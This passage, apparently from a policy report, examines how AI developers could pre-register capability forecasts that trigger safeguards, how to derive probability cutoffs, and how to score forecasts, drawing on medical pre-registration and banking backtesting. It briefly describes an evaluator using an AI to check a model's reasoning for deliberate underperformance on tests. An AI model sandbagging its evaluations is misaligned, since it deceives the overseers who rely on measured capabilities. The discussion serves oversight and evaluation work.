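Staff can also object. Many see the pilot results, and those who think managers picked a convenient curve can complain internally, tell an embedded evaluator or resign. But many own shares in the company and may honestly prefer the later date too.

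Predicting a capability later than it arrives does not by itself show bias. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. People with no safeguards to implement made the same mistake a self-interested company would have. Proving bias requires showing that a company's forecasts err in its favour more often than other people's do.

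### Whether tests leave less freedom

Triggers based on observed capabilities also leave developers many choices. Developers pick the tests, decide how hard to try to get the model's best performance, and interpret the results. A test with a simple set-up can miss nearly half of what a model can do, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's software scores showed. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the results were weak evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing.

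Outsiders have ways to check a test. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR had an AI system read the model's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming, and got OpenAI to answer a checklist about how it had trained and tested the model. METR reported in *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that this increased its confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. An assessor cannot run these checks on a model that does not exist yet, but could run them on the pilot models.

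Forecasts therefore give a company more freedom to influence when safeguards are triggered than test scores alone do. A forecast extrapolates from test scores, so a company that can bias the tests can also bias the forecast. The company also chooses the curve, the time window, the models and the allowance for post-training. By making each choice slightly in its favour, it can move the forecast date by a year without any single choice looking unreasonable.

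Forecasts do have the advantage that developers make their choices earlier. The developer in the January example picks its curve before it knows how the model will score. When it picks the tests in September, it has a finished model, a launch date in October and competitors about to release their own models. If the forecast was too low, the developer also finds out within months, when it tests the model, but it may not find out that a test was too easy until after an incident.

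Developers' extra freedom in forecasting is much less dangerous if a forecast can only bring safeguards forward. If a company must build safeguards as soon as either a forecast exceeds the cutoff or a test result reaches the threshold, even the most self-serving forecast can't delay them past the point when test results would have required them anyway. The freedom does real damage if a low forecast also lets a company, for example, skip expensive tests, narrow its safety margin or stop security work it has already begun.

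## Fixing the forecasting method and the probability cutoff in advance

A developer has less room to choose a convenient forecast if it pre-registers its forecasting method with an outsider before its pilot runs finish. It would still make the judgement calls described in the previous section, but without knowing which of them would delay its safeguards.

### What the protocol has to fix

Abaluck wants every forecast to be as precise as a contract on a prediction market, where people bet on whether an event will happen. The proposal's technical appendix lists five components of a forecast: the event the forecast is conditional on, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the places and people covered, and the model's causal role in the outcome. The GPT-7 forecast described earlier specifies all five.

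A capability forecast needs the same components in a slightly different form. The outcome is a test result, the people are the novices in the trial, and a control group working without the model shows its causal role. The protocol also needs entries for how the company calculates the probability and what it must then do. Before its pilot runs, the January developer might deposit something like this (the numbers are invented):

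| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Capability and test | In a trial by an outside laboratory, at least 20% of novices with the model complete a safe substitute for weapon-making, and at most 5% of novices without it do |
| Conditioning event | The company trains the planned model with up to 1.5 times the planned compute, and testers use a version without filters |
| Horizon | Training ends by August 31 and the trial by December 31 |
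| Data | Scores of all the company's models from the past three years, released or not, and three pilot runs |
| Model class | Three named curves with equal weights |
| Post-training allowance | The largest published gain from post-training on an unchanged base model |
| Cutoff | 4% |
| Safeguards | Misuse filters and stronger security, ready before release |
| Amendments | An outside body must approve any change that could delay safeguards, before the company sees new results |
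| Switching off | The trial finds no crossing, and forecasts for the next model stay below a second, lower cutoff for six months |

The post-training entry alone can decide whether the trigger fires. The company in the previous section had a 127-point model and a threshold of 145, and it forecast 134 after allowing for an average gain. If it allowed for a gain as large as the one from GPT-4o to o3, it would forecast 149. The average gain is a reasonable guide to the most likely score, but a trigger with a low probability cutoff also has to account for an unusually high score.

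When several curves fit about equally well, the protocol should average their probabilities rather than their dates. For the developer whose loss would reach 0.70 in 4.6 months on one slope and 2.7 years on the other, averaging the dates puts the crossing about 19 months away, so with a 12-month lead time the developer could wait another seven months. But if the developer gives each slope a 50% chance, the probability of a crossing within 12 months is already about 50%.

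A company with several thresholds also needs a rule for combining them. Abaluck suggests choosing the rule beforehand, for example using the highest of the separate risks. But if three independent risks are 3% each, the highest is below a 4% cutoff, while the chance that at least one occurs is almost 9%. Koessler and colleagues describe how American regulators of rocket launches replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. A cutoff is hard to interpret unless the protocol states which risks and what period it covers.

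METR's template requires a committee to approve changes at least two weeks before they take effect, and the company publishes them with a changelog. This makes changes visible, but a company could still switch curves after seeing alarming pilot results. *Practical routes to preregistration* describes a stricter model that academic journals use, called a Registered Report. Reviewers approve a study plan before the researchers collect any data, and the journal promises to publish whatever they find. After that, the researchers can make only minor changes, and the editor must approve them. For a forecast trigger, an outside assessor could review changes as the editor does.

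Abaluck would end a pause once the forecast probability of disaster, given that development resumes, has stayed lower for a fixed period. That works for a forecast of harm, which falls as safeguards improve, but not for a forecast of capability, because a paused training run would be just as likely to cross the threshold if the company restarted it. A pause triggered by a capability forecast should therefore end when the safeguards are ready.

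### Deriving the cutoff

Abaluck doesn't set a cutoff, except to say that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action. For ordinary safeguards, we can derive a cutoff from costs and benefits. Let C be the cost of the safeguards, L the expected harm if a model crosses the threshold without them, p the probability of a crossing within the lead time, and e the share of the harm that the safeguards prevent. (Earlier sections used C for compute and L for lead time.)

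Without safeguards, the expected harm is pL. With them, society pays C and still faces p(1 − e)L. Building them is worthwhile when

C + p(1 − e)L < pL

which simplifies to p × e × L > C. The cutoff is therefore

q = C / (e × L)

If the safeguards cost $200 million and prevent half of the $10 billion of harm expected from a model that crosses the threshold, the cutoff is 0.2 / (0.5 × 10), or 4%. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives a probability of 4% on 25 occasions. Building safeguards every time costs $5 billion. On average, one of the 25 models crosses the threshold and the safeguards prevent $5 billion of harm, so the rule breaks even although the other 24 alarms are false.

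Weather forecasters have used this reasoning for decades. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a weather-forecasting model, gives the standard rule that people should protect themselves whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds the ratio of the cost of protection to the loss they would otherwise suffer. People with different ratios should therefore use different cutoffs for the same forecast. In our example, a 50% cutoff would be right only if the safeguards cost $2.5 billion.

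Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, simulated 10 million earthquakes in California with a warning system that knew each one's size and location perfectly. The system sent an alert when damaging shaking was at least 50% likely. For very strong shaking, 63% of the outcomes were missed alerts, 25% were correct alerts and the rest were false alarms. Users who could tolerate false alarms did better with a much lower alert level. Misses were so common partly because small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones and a few shake the ground much harder than expected. AI models do not follow that pattern, so a 50% cutoff might miss fewer of their crossings, but it would still treat a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

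The hardest number to estimate is L. Karnofsky looks for threats with a substantial chance of more than $10 billion in damage, or a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion. A 10% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe gives our $10 billion, but another analyst could easily arrive at a figure ten times higher or lower:

| Expected harm from a crossing | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 40% |
| $10 billion | 4% |
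| $100 billion | 0.4% |

The January developer's 60% forecast would trigger safeguards in all three cases, while a 10% forecast would trigger them in two. If the three harm values are equally likely, the cutoff should be based on their average, $37 billion, which gives about 1.1%. Averaging the three cutoffs instead would give about 15%, which is too high because it overweights the case with the least harm.

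Uncertainty about harm therefore lowers the cutoff, and can lower it too far. Someone who adds a 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster adds $100 billion to L and brings the cutoff below 0.4%, whatever the other evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about forecasts of catastrophe apply fully to such estimates. A regulator could limit the problem by publishing a value for L, with its reasoning, and using it for every company.

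The regulator would also have to decide whether to treat one large disaster as worse than many small ones with the same total damage. Koessler and colleagues report that Dutch nuclear rules do, requiring an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely. If a regulator applied the same rule to AI, a tenfold increase in L would lower the cutoff a hundredfold, from 4% to 0.04%.

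A company choosing its own cutoff would set it much higher. In the previous section, a company without safeguards lost $320 million in sales. If it cared only about those lost sales, and the safeguards cost $200 million, it would build them early only if a crossing were at least 63% likely. It would not act on the January forecast of 60%, even though that is fifteen times the cutoff that makes sense for society.

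A low cutoff also makes the forecast's margin of error matter more. In the earlier lead-time example, the expected crossing was 9.5 months away with a standard deviation of four months, so there was a 4% chance that it would come within 2.5 months. If the company instead put the standard deviation at two months, the 4% point would be six months away, and it could start building 3.5 months later without changing its central estimate. The protocol should therefore base the margin on how far off past forecasts were, since a curve can fit old data closely and still predict badly.

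### Cheap steps early, costly steps later

Because the cutoff depends on cost, a protocol can have several cutoffs. *From El Niño forecasts to proportionate public health action* argues that health agencies can tolerate more false alarms for inexpensive steps that are useful anyway, such as reviewing laboratory preparedness, and need more confidence before they redeploy staff on a large scale. Disaster-relief agencies also release money in stages, as a later section describes.

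The table applies the formula to four steps, using the same $10 billion of harm. The costs and benefits are invented, and the last column comes from the forecast with a mean of 9.5 months.

| Step | Lead time | Cost | Extra harm prevented | Cutoff | Chance of a crossing within the lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design harder tests | 12 months | $5 million | 5% | 1% | 73% |
| Build misuse filters | 6 months | $200 million | 50% | 4% | 19% |
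| Strengthen security | 24 months | $600 million | 20% | 30% | over 99% |
| Pause training | None | $1.5 billion | 20% | 75% | under 1% |

The company should start the first three steps now. Expensive steps such as the security work need a high probability that the threshold will be crossed before they are finished, but the security work takes so long that this is almost certain. A pause takes effect at once, so the company loses nothing by waiting for much stronger evidence before pausing.

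Other industries use stages too. Koessler and colleagues describe a system with two risk limits that began in Britain. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable. Between the limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI rule could copy this middle stage by requiring a company to take every step that passes the cost test, without naming the steps in advance. The rule would then cover safeguards that nobody has invented yet. But critics of the British system call it vague, and a company could argue for a long time about what is disproportionate.

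### When it pays to wait

The formula compares acting now with never acting, but a company can also wait for a better forecast. Suppose that in two months the pilot runs will show for certain whether the model will cross the threshold. The company could then build safeguards only if it needs them, though it would start two months late. Let d be the share of their protection that it loses by starting late. Acting now is better when

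p × d × e × L > (1 − p) × C

The left side is the expected harm from starting late, and the right side is the expected saving from avoiding a false alarm. With a 10% forecast, the saving is $180 million, and waiting is better if the delay loses less than 36% of the protection. At 60%, the saving falls to $80 million, and waiting is better only if the delay loses less than about 3%.

Waiting is often sensible when the harm comes only from public use, because the company can hold back the release and d is small. d is much larger when the harm could come from theft of the model or internal use. Real pilot runs also give uncertain results, which makes waiting less useful than the formula implies.

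*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) examines the same trade-off for the technology itself. In the model, people learn about a technology's dangers both by scaling it up and by waiting. Scaling up is irreversible, so holding back now preserves the option of stopping if bad news arrives, but it also postpones the benefits. The company knows at least as much as the regulator but may ignore some of the harm to everyone else.

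They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the company can scale in each period and updating the cap as information arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology. A company that scales more slowly must have its own reason for caution, and they show that its slower pace never leaves society worse off. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this cap is also the only robust rule that the regulator will never have a reason to abandon.

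For a forecast trigger, this suggests fixing how the safeguards respond to new information and letting the safeguards change as forecasts do. Abaluck cites the result and proposes setting such speed limits in terms of conditional forecasts. The result is a theorem about a simplified world in which a technology is either good or bad and the regulator knows the value of each outcome, so it supports adaptive rules in general but not any particular cutoff.

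### What pre-registration has achieved in medicine and psychology

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. None of the earlier trials had registered their outcomes in advance, and all of the later ones had.

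Other things also changed around 2000, and fewer good heart drugs may have been in development. But Kaplan and Irvin found that the share of trials using a placebo was about the same in both periods, so tougher comparisons don't explain the drop. Also, 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one, and without registration, researchers could have presented those trials as successes. An AI developer could similarly calculate several forecasts and report the one with the latest date.

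Registering a study without a complete analysis plan often does little to prevent p-hacking, which is trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in leading economics journals. Registrations were frequently too vague to constrain researchers, and an earlier version of the paper reports that registered studies overall looked no better than unregistered ones. Registered studies with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. *Preregistration in practice* likewise found that preregistered psychology studies had larger samples than similar studies, but no lower share of positive results. A protocol that says only "we will extrapolate from pilot runs" would probably achieve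 little.

Researchers also depart from their plans, often without saying so. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled 70 assessments covering 6,314 studies, nearly all in medicine, and estimated that 29 to 37% had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Some of these studies may have disclosed the change. In psychology, *Comparing dream to reality* found departures in 25 of 27 preregistered studies, only one of which disclosed them all. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of preregistered sports-science papers that stated a hypothesis had registered a different hypothesis or none.

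Hardly anyone checks published papers against their registrations. The 2023 review found only one article that had tried to correct the discrepancies it identified, and a later trial found that sending registration details to peer reviewers had no effect. The blog post *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (Jessica, 2024) describes how *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a paper that had credited rigorous practices for its replicable results. The journal did so partly because the authors had not preregistered the analyses behind the paper's main claim, although they said they had. It investigated only after two outside researchers published a critique, and took more than seven months.

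An AI developer could avoid much of this by depositing the program that turns scores into a probability, along with a written plan. An assessor could then run the program on the pilot results and compare its output with the developer's forecast the same day. This wouldn't help if the developer gave the assessor incomplete scores, so someone would still have to check the data.

### When training methods change

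The most serious objection is that a fixed protocol goes out of date. A straight-line forecast deposited by a company in May 2024 would have failed to predict o1 that December. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* warns that strict preregistration can lock researchers into a faulty plan, and *Comparing dream to reality* calls following a deficient plan bad statistical judgement. Abaluck notes a similar problem with compute, which is less informative about reasoning models because they do so much of their computing while answering.

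A protocol can include conditions under which it expires. For example, it might lapse after six months, when a model scores more than three points above its forecast, or when a new training method adds more than three points in pilot runs. Until the outside body approves a replacement, the rule would fall back to a precautionary trigger and require safeguards unless tests can rule out a crossing. This would give the company a strong reason to update its method quickly. METR's template similarly requires companies to repeat tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months.

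The company should also be free to depart from the protocol whenever this means safeguards start earlier, as long as it does so openly. Bennett and colleagues examined more papers than planned because so few were preregistered, and they merged two categories of journal. They reported both changes along with the results of the original analysis. A developer could likewise publish the forecasts from both the old and new protocols.

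None of this helps if the first sign of a new method is the finished model. The expiry rule would catch the method if the company first tries it in small pilot runs, as most would, and reports those runs.

### Forecasts just below the cutoff

If a forecast of 4% triggers safeguards, a developer has a strong reason to forecast 3.9%. Researchers face a similar temptation, because journals prefer results with a p-value below 0.05. Bennett and colleagues cite a study that found far too many p-values just under 0.05 across almost 1,700 sports-science articles.

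One remedy is to phase in the safeguards, which reduces the incentive to lower the forecast slightly. Instead of requiring $200 million of safeguards at 4% and nothing at 3.9%, a rule could require $50 million for each percentage point up to four. Lowering the forecast by 0.1 points would then save $5 million instead of $200 million. But half-built filters may provide much less than half of the protection, so early spending should go to measures that are useful by themselves, such as tests and monitoring.

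Another option is to draw the cutoff at random after the company submits its forecast, say between 2% and 6%. A company that lowered its forecast from 4.1% to 3.9% would reduce the chance of triggering the rule from about 53% to 48%, and would have to lower it to 2% to be certain of avoiding the rule. Companies and courts would probably dislike a lottery, though.

Track records offer little protection against understated forecasts at such low probabilities. A company that forecast 3.9% on 20 occasions when the true chance was 10% would see about two crossings, compared with about one if its forecasts were accurate. Luck could easily account for the difference, so the protocol needs an assessor who can inspect the calculation.

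### When safeguards hide the answer

If a company builds safeguards and no disaster follows, the forecast of harm may have been wrong or the safeguards may have worked. Abaluck's GPT-7 forecast is conditional on a release without enhanced safeguards, so if OpenAI adds them, nobody will learn whether the forecast was right. Abaluck concedes that regulators would ideally know how each possible measure would change the risk, but thinks such forecasts would depend too heavily on the details of each measure.

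A forecast of capability mostly avoids the problem, because filters and better security don't change what the underlying model can do. Testers can remove the filters and run the trial as planned, which is why the example protocol specifies a version without them. But some safeguards do change the model. If a company removes dangerous biology from the training data, the new model may fail the test as a result. The protocol should state whether the forecast assumes such filtering, and the company could estimate the effect by training two small models, one with the material and one without.

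If the safeguard is a pause, there is no finished model to test. The assessor can still compare the forecast with any pilot runs the company completed, but should otherwise record the forecast as unresolved. Counting it as a false alarm would penalise the company for acting on its own forecast.

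## Scoring developers' forecasts against what their models could do

A pre-registered forecast is useful evidence only once someone compares it with the result. If regulators did this for several years, they could learn how far to trust each developer and discourage careless or dishonest forecasts. Banking regulators have done something similar since the late 1990s. But AI developers have published very few forecasts that anyone could score.

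### How to score a forecast

The Brier score of a forecast is (r − y)², where r is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a developer gives three models a 10%, 30% and 80% chance of crossing a capability threshold, and only the last one crosses. The scores are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.04, an average of about 0.05. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

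A developer can be well calibrated and still not score well. If one model in five crosses the capability threshold, a developer that forecasts 20% every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the dangerous models from the others. It would average 0.16, while a developer that always knew which models would cross would score zero.

A forecast of a date can be broken into several yes-or-no forecasts. If a developer gives a 20% chance of a crossing by March, 50% by September and 80% by the following March, and the crossing comes in June, the three scores are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.11.

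For a forecast of a test result, the scorer can record the size and direction of the error. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best results on several benchmarks at the end of 2025, so we can now check the agent forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues described earlier:

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Best result by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 80.9% |
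| Cybench | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 |

The Cybench forecast was 16 points too low, but a forecast of no change from models' 35% score at the start of the year would have been 47 points too low. On RE-Bench, models reached the level of human experts about a year before the central forecast of December 2026, although the result covers only five of the seven tasks. That date was inside the forecast's 95% interval, but an interval almost eight years wide is rarely wrong and of little use to a regulator.

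Date errors can also be expressed as the actual pace relative to the predicted one. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates that events have unfolded 70–90% as fast as predicted in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. At 80%, an event predicted for 20 months ahead would take 25 months. By November, however, Mowshowitz judged that the doubling of Anthropic's pace had come several months ahead of the same scenario. A forecast can be too fast on one quantity and too slow on another, so the scorer should choose the quantities before the results are known.

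### When a score stops rewarding honesty

Suppose a developer believes that the chance of a crossing is p, but reports r. Its expected Brier score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the report, and (r − p)² is zero only when r equals p. A forecaster who cares only about the score therefore does best by reporting honestly. Statisticians call such a scoring rule proper.

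Proper scoring rules no longer guarantee honest forecasts when the forecaster cares what people do with the forecast. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a rented hall if rain is likely enough. A weather forecaster related to the hall's owner has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

An AI developer usually has a reason to understate the chance that its model will cross a capability threshold. Suppose it must build $200 million of safeguards if its forecast is 4% or more, and it pays a fine equal to F times its Brier score, so F is the fine for forecasting 0% before a crossing that happens. If the developer believes the chance is 10%, reporting just under 4% saves $200 million and raises the expected fine by F × 0.06². Honest reporting is then cheaper only if F is more than about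 $56 billion. If the developer believes the chance is 60%, an F of about $640 million is enough. Fines can therefore deter a developer from hiding a crossing it thinks likely, but they are nearly useless around the low cutoffs that severe harms call for.

Boutilier's solution is to compensate the forecaster for the decision as well as scoring the forecast. Here the regulator would refund the $200 million whenever a forecast triggered safeguards, perhaps from a levy on all developers. The developer would then have no stake in the decision, and even a small fine would make an honest forecast its best option. But this works only if the regulator knows the developer's cost. If the real cost is $20 million more than the refund and F is $1 billion, the developer can still profit by understating the probability by up to 14 percentage points. Boutilier derives general limits of this kind and shows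 that the penalty needs to be steep only near the cutoff, where a small misstatement can change the decision. A slightly overgenerous refund would push forecasts up instead, which would waste money but not reduce safety.

### Eight models and two crossings

Suppose a developer gives each of eight models a 10% chance of crossing, and two of them cross. It expected 0.8 crossings on average, so the forecasts look too low. But if they were honest and accurate, the chance of two or more crossings would be

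1 − 0.9⁸ − 8 × 0.1 × 0.9⁷ = 1 − 0.430 − 0.383 ≈ 19%

The developer has not clearly erred. A regulator that waited for three crossings before penalising anyone would punish an accurate developer only 4% of the time. But a developer whose models each had a 25% chance of crossing would escape a penalty 68% of the time.

Eight models may also provide much less evidence than eight independent trials. Once one model crosses a threshold, its successors almost certainly will too, so a developer can be scored on only about one crossing per threshold. A single improvement in training could also take a model past several thresholds at once.

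The remedy is to score forecasts of many intermediate quantities. Before each release, a developer could forecast the model's pretraining loss, its time horizon and its scores on 20 benchmarks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests less obvious candidates. The company has published measures of how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees the actions of AI agents, and how it allocates compute, and it plans to have embedded outsiders monitor these measures. Forecasting their values each quarter would add several scorable forecasts a year.

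Assessors can also check these quantities against one another. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates from a simple model that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must be speeding up the company's researchers about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. If a developer forecast a doubled pace but only a twofold speed-up for its researchers, an assessor could ask it to explain the discrepancy.

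A developer that forecasts benchmark scores well may still forecast thresholds badly. Participants in the survey that Epoch AI analysed came close on most benchmarks, but gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons to High in 2025, which it did. A developer's benchmark record is better evidence of honest forecasting than of understanding what a benchmark score means for an attacker.

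### What developers have forecast so far

The public record is very thin. These are the main cases through November 2026:

| Forecast | Outcome | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-4's loss and programming pass rates | Mostly very close | Yes, but OpenAI published the forecasts with the results |
| Anthropic, February 2025: "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 | Applied ASL-3 in May without establishing a crossing | No number and no settled outcome |
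| OpenAI, June 2025: upcoming models expected to reach High in biology | Treated a model as High in July without definitive evidence | No number and no settled outcome |
| Anthropic, February 2026: staff survey on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months | No sign that it could | Only as "below 50%" |
| Anthropic: "powerful AI" by early 2027 | Not yet due | Only if people agree on what counts |
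| Anthropic, November 2, 2026: "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI research | Declared it met on November 10 | No probability, and Anthropic judged the outcome |

Before releasing a model, no developer appears to have published a numerical probability that it would cross one of the developer's own thresholds. Only the GPT-4 forecasts had both numbers and clear results, and outsiders might never have heard of them if they had failed.

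The staff survey came closest to a proper threshold forecast. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic asked 16 employees about the next three months. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. If the model did not reach the threshold, their Brier scores would be 0.0001 and 0.20, so the survey answers can't be used to separate an excellent forecast from a poor one.

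Five of the 16 participants first gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with those five, then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, though one had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Following up only with people whose answers implied more risk can only shift the result towards lower risk. METR recommended neutral wording, more participants, and either an option such as "<1%" or a free choice of percentage.

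Forecasts are also hard to score when developers change their definitions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the new definitions are more specific than the old ones. The added detail should make future forecasts easier to score, but nobody can cleanly score a forecast about the old threshold against a test of the new one. OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk categories in April 2025, which left the survey's question about that category without an answer.

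Estimates of current capabilities also change. Mowshowitz follows the estimates of Anthropic's speed-up through the autumn, from at least 1.5 times in a system card about six weeks before METR's November report, to about 1.7 times in a later card, to about 1.9 times once the newest internal models were included. METR was also less sure than Anthropic was in its public report that the July models fell short of the threshold. A forecast made in the spring that Anthropic would not cross the threshold by August could therefore count as right or wrong, depending on whose estimate the scorer used.

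Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" has the same problem on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains that Anthropic often describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and that co-founder Jack Clark confirmed the view in September 2025. To estimate the prediction's probability, Redwood Research had to supply its own detailed definition, and it arrived at about 6%. If we read Anthropic's prediction as a 70% chance and nothing of the kind arrives, Anthropic's Brier score will be 0.49 and Redwood's under 0.004. If it does arrive, Anthropic's score will be 0.09 and Redwood's 0.88.

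Developers may have better forecasts that they keep private. Anthropic, for example, showed METR unpublished forecasts for a future model. An assessor with this access could keep the forecasts confidential and publish only a score once the model arrives. A score such as "too low on 9 of 12 measures, by two months of progress on average" would reveal very little to competitors about how Anthropic trains its models.

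### How regulators test banks' forecasts

Regulators have long attached consequences to a company's forecasting record. The Basle Committee, a group of banking supervisors, set out one such scheme in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). It applies to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses. Each quarter, the bank counts its "exceptions", the days in the past year when its loss exceeded the one-day-in-100 figure described earlier. Over a year of about 250 trading days, a bank with an accurate model would average 2.5 exceptions.

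The bank's capital requirement is a multiple of its own forecast, and the multiple rises with the number of exceptions. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* gives the current figures:

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

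If two banks report the same risk, one with ten exceptions must hold a third more capital than one with four. In severe cases, the supervisor can stop a bank from using its model.

The Committee chose zones because no single cutoff worked. A cutoff at five exceptions would penalize an accurate bank in about 11% of years. With a cutoff at seven, a bank whose forecasts cover only 97% of days would escape a penalty in 37.5% of years. If trading results follow a normal distribution, that bank is reporting about a fifth less risk than it should. In the amber zone, the bank can explain its exceptions, and the penalty grows with their number. An accurate bank would land in the red zone only about once in 4,000 years.

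Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the forecasts cover 98% of days instead of 99%, and the Committee set the penalty, an increase, at roughly the amount needed to make up the difference.

The current rules close two loopholes. Any day for which a bank cannot produce a forecast or a result counts as an exception. The bank must also compare its forecast with both its actual result and the result it would have had if it had kept the previous day's holdings, and the larger count of exceptions applies. The second comparison separates forecast errors from the effects of later trades. Even so, as described earlier, researchers found that banks under-reported their risk while these rules were in force.

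### A version for AI developers

Suppose that before each release, a developer sets a ceiling for each of 20 test results and is 95% sure of each ceiling. With four releases a year, it would make 80 forecasts, and an accurate developer should see about four exceptions, meaning results above their ceilings. If the results were independent, the Committee's method would put the amber zone at 7 to 12 exceptions and the red zone at 13 or more. A developer whose ceilings held only 80% of the time would average 16 exceptions a year and be in the red zone in more than 80% of years.

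The consequences could also follow the banking rules. In the amber zone, the regulator could increase the developer's forecasts, for example by treating a predicted gain of 10 points as 12, so that safeguards start earlier. In the red zone, the regulator could require the developer to use a precautionary trigger instead of its own forecasts, just as trading desks with too many exceptions must switch to the regulators' standard formula.

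The forecast trigger would have to use the same ceilings, because otherwise a developer could avoid every exception by setting them very high. A bank that sets very high ceilings needs more capital immediately, and a developer that did so should have to build safeguards immediately. A cancelled test or a redefined threshold should count as an exception unless an outside assessor approved the change. If the developer trained with more compute than planned, the assessor should recalculate the forecast with the actual amount, so that the extra compute doesn't affect how the forecasting method is judged.

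Correlation is the biggest problem. The Committee's calculations assume that each day is independent of the others, but a model that does unexpectedly well on one test usually does well on the rest, as the results of Ruan and colleagues imply. If all 20 of a model's results were perfectly correlated, 80 forecasts would contain only as much information as four. Even an accurate developer would then have about a 19% chance each year of releasing a model that beat all its ceilings, which would put the developer in the red zone. Real results are less correlated than that, but a regulator would still need wider zones, several years of data, and forecasts that tend to be wrong for different reasons, such as forecasts of loss, hacking scores and the amount of work that staff delegate to AI.

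A developer that ran its own tests could also hide forecasts that were too low by testing its models poorly, since an exception occurs only when tests show a model doing better than forecast. Outsiders would have to run at least some of the tests, and the scoring would have to include unreleased models, because they may be the most capable.

Finally, the penalties come only after forecasts have failed. A bank with ten exceptions can usually afford its losses and raise more capital. But if a developer understates the chance that a model will cross a dangerous capability threshold and a disaster follows, a stricter multiplier the next year won't undo the harm. Backtesting on harmless questions can identify unreliable forecasters before their forecasts matter, but only if regulators start collecting the data early enough.

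### Forecasts that change what they predict

Banks' loss forecasts barely affect markets, but a forecast that triggers safeguards can change the result it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example from Covid-19, in which a forecast of rising cases leads to social distancing, which prevents the rise.

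In an extreme case, a developer's response to a forecast could make any single probability wrong. Suppose the developer removes dangerous biology from the training data whenever the forecast chance of crossing a capability threshold is above 50%. The model is certain to cross the threshold with this material and certain not to without it. A forecast of 60% then leads to no crossing, and a forecast of 40% leads to a crossing. Boeken and colleagues recommend making the forecast conditional on the response. The correct forecast is then 100% if the developer keeps the material and 0% if it removes it.

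Conditional forecasts add a difficulty because the scorer sees the result of only one choice. Suppose the chance of a crossing is 50% with the material and zero without it. The best possible expected Brier score is 0.25 if the developer keeps the material and zero if the developer removes it. A forecaster who cares only about the score would exaggerate the risk of keeping the material, so that the developer removes it and nobody can test the forecast. A developer that wants to keep the material is tempted to understate that risk.

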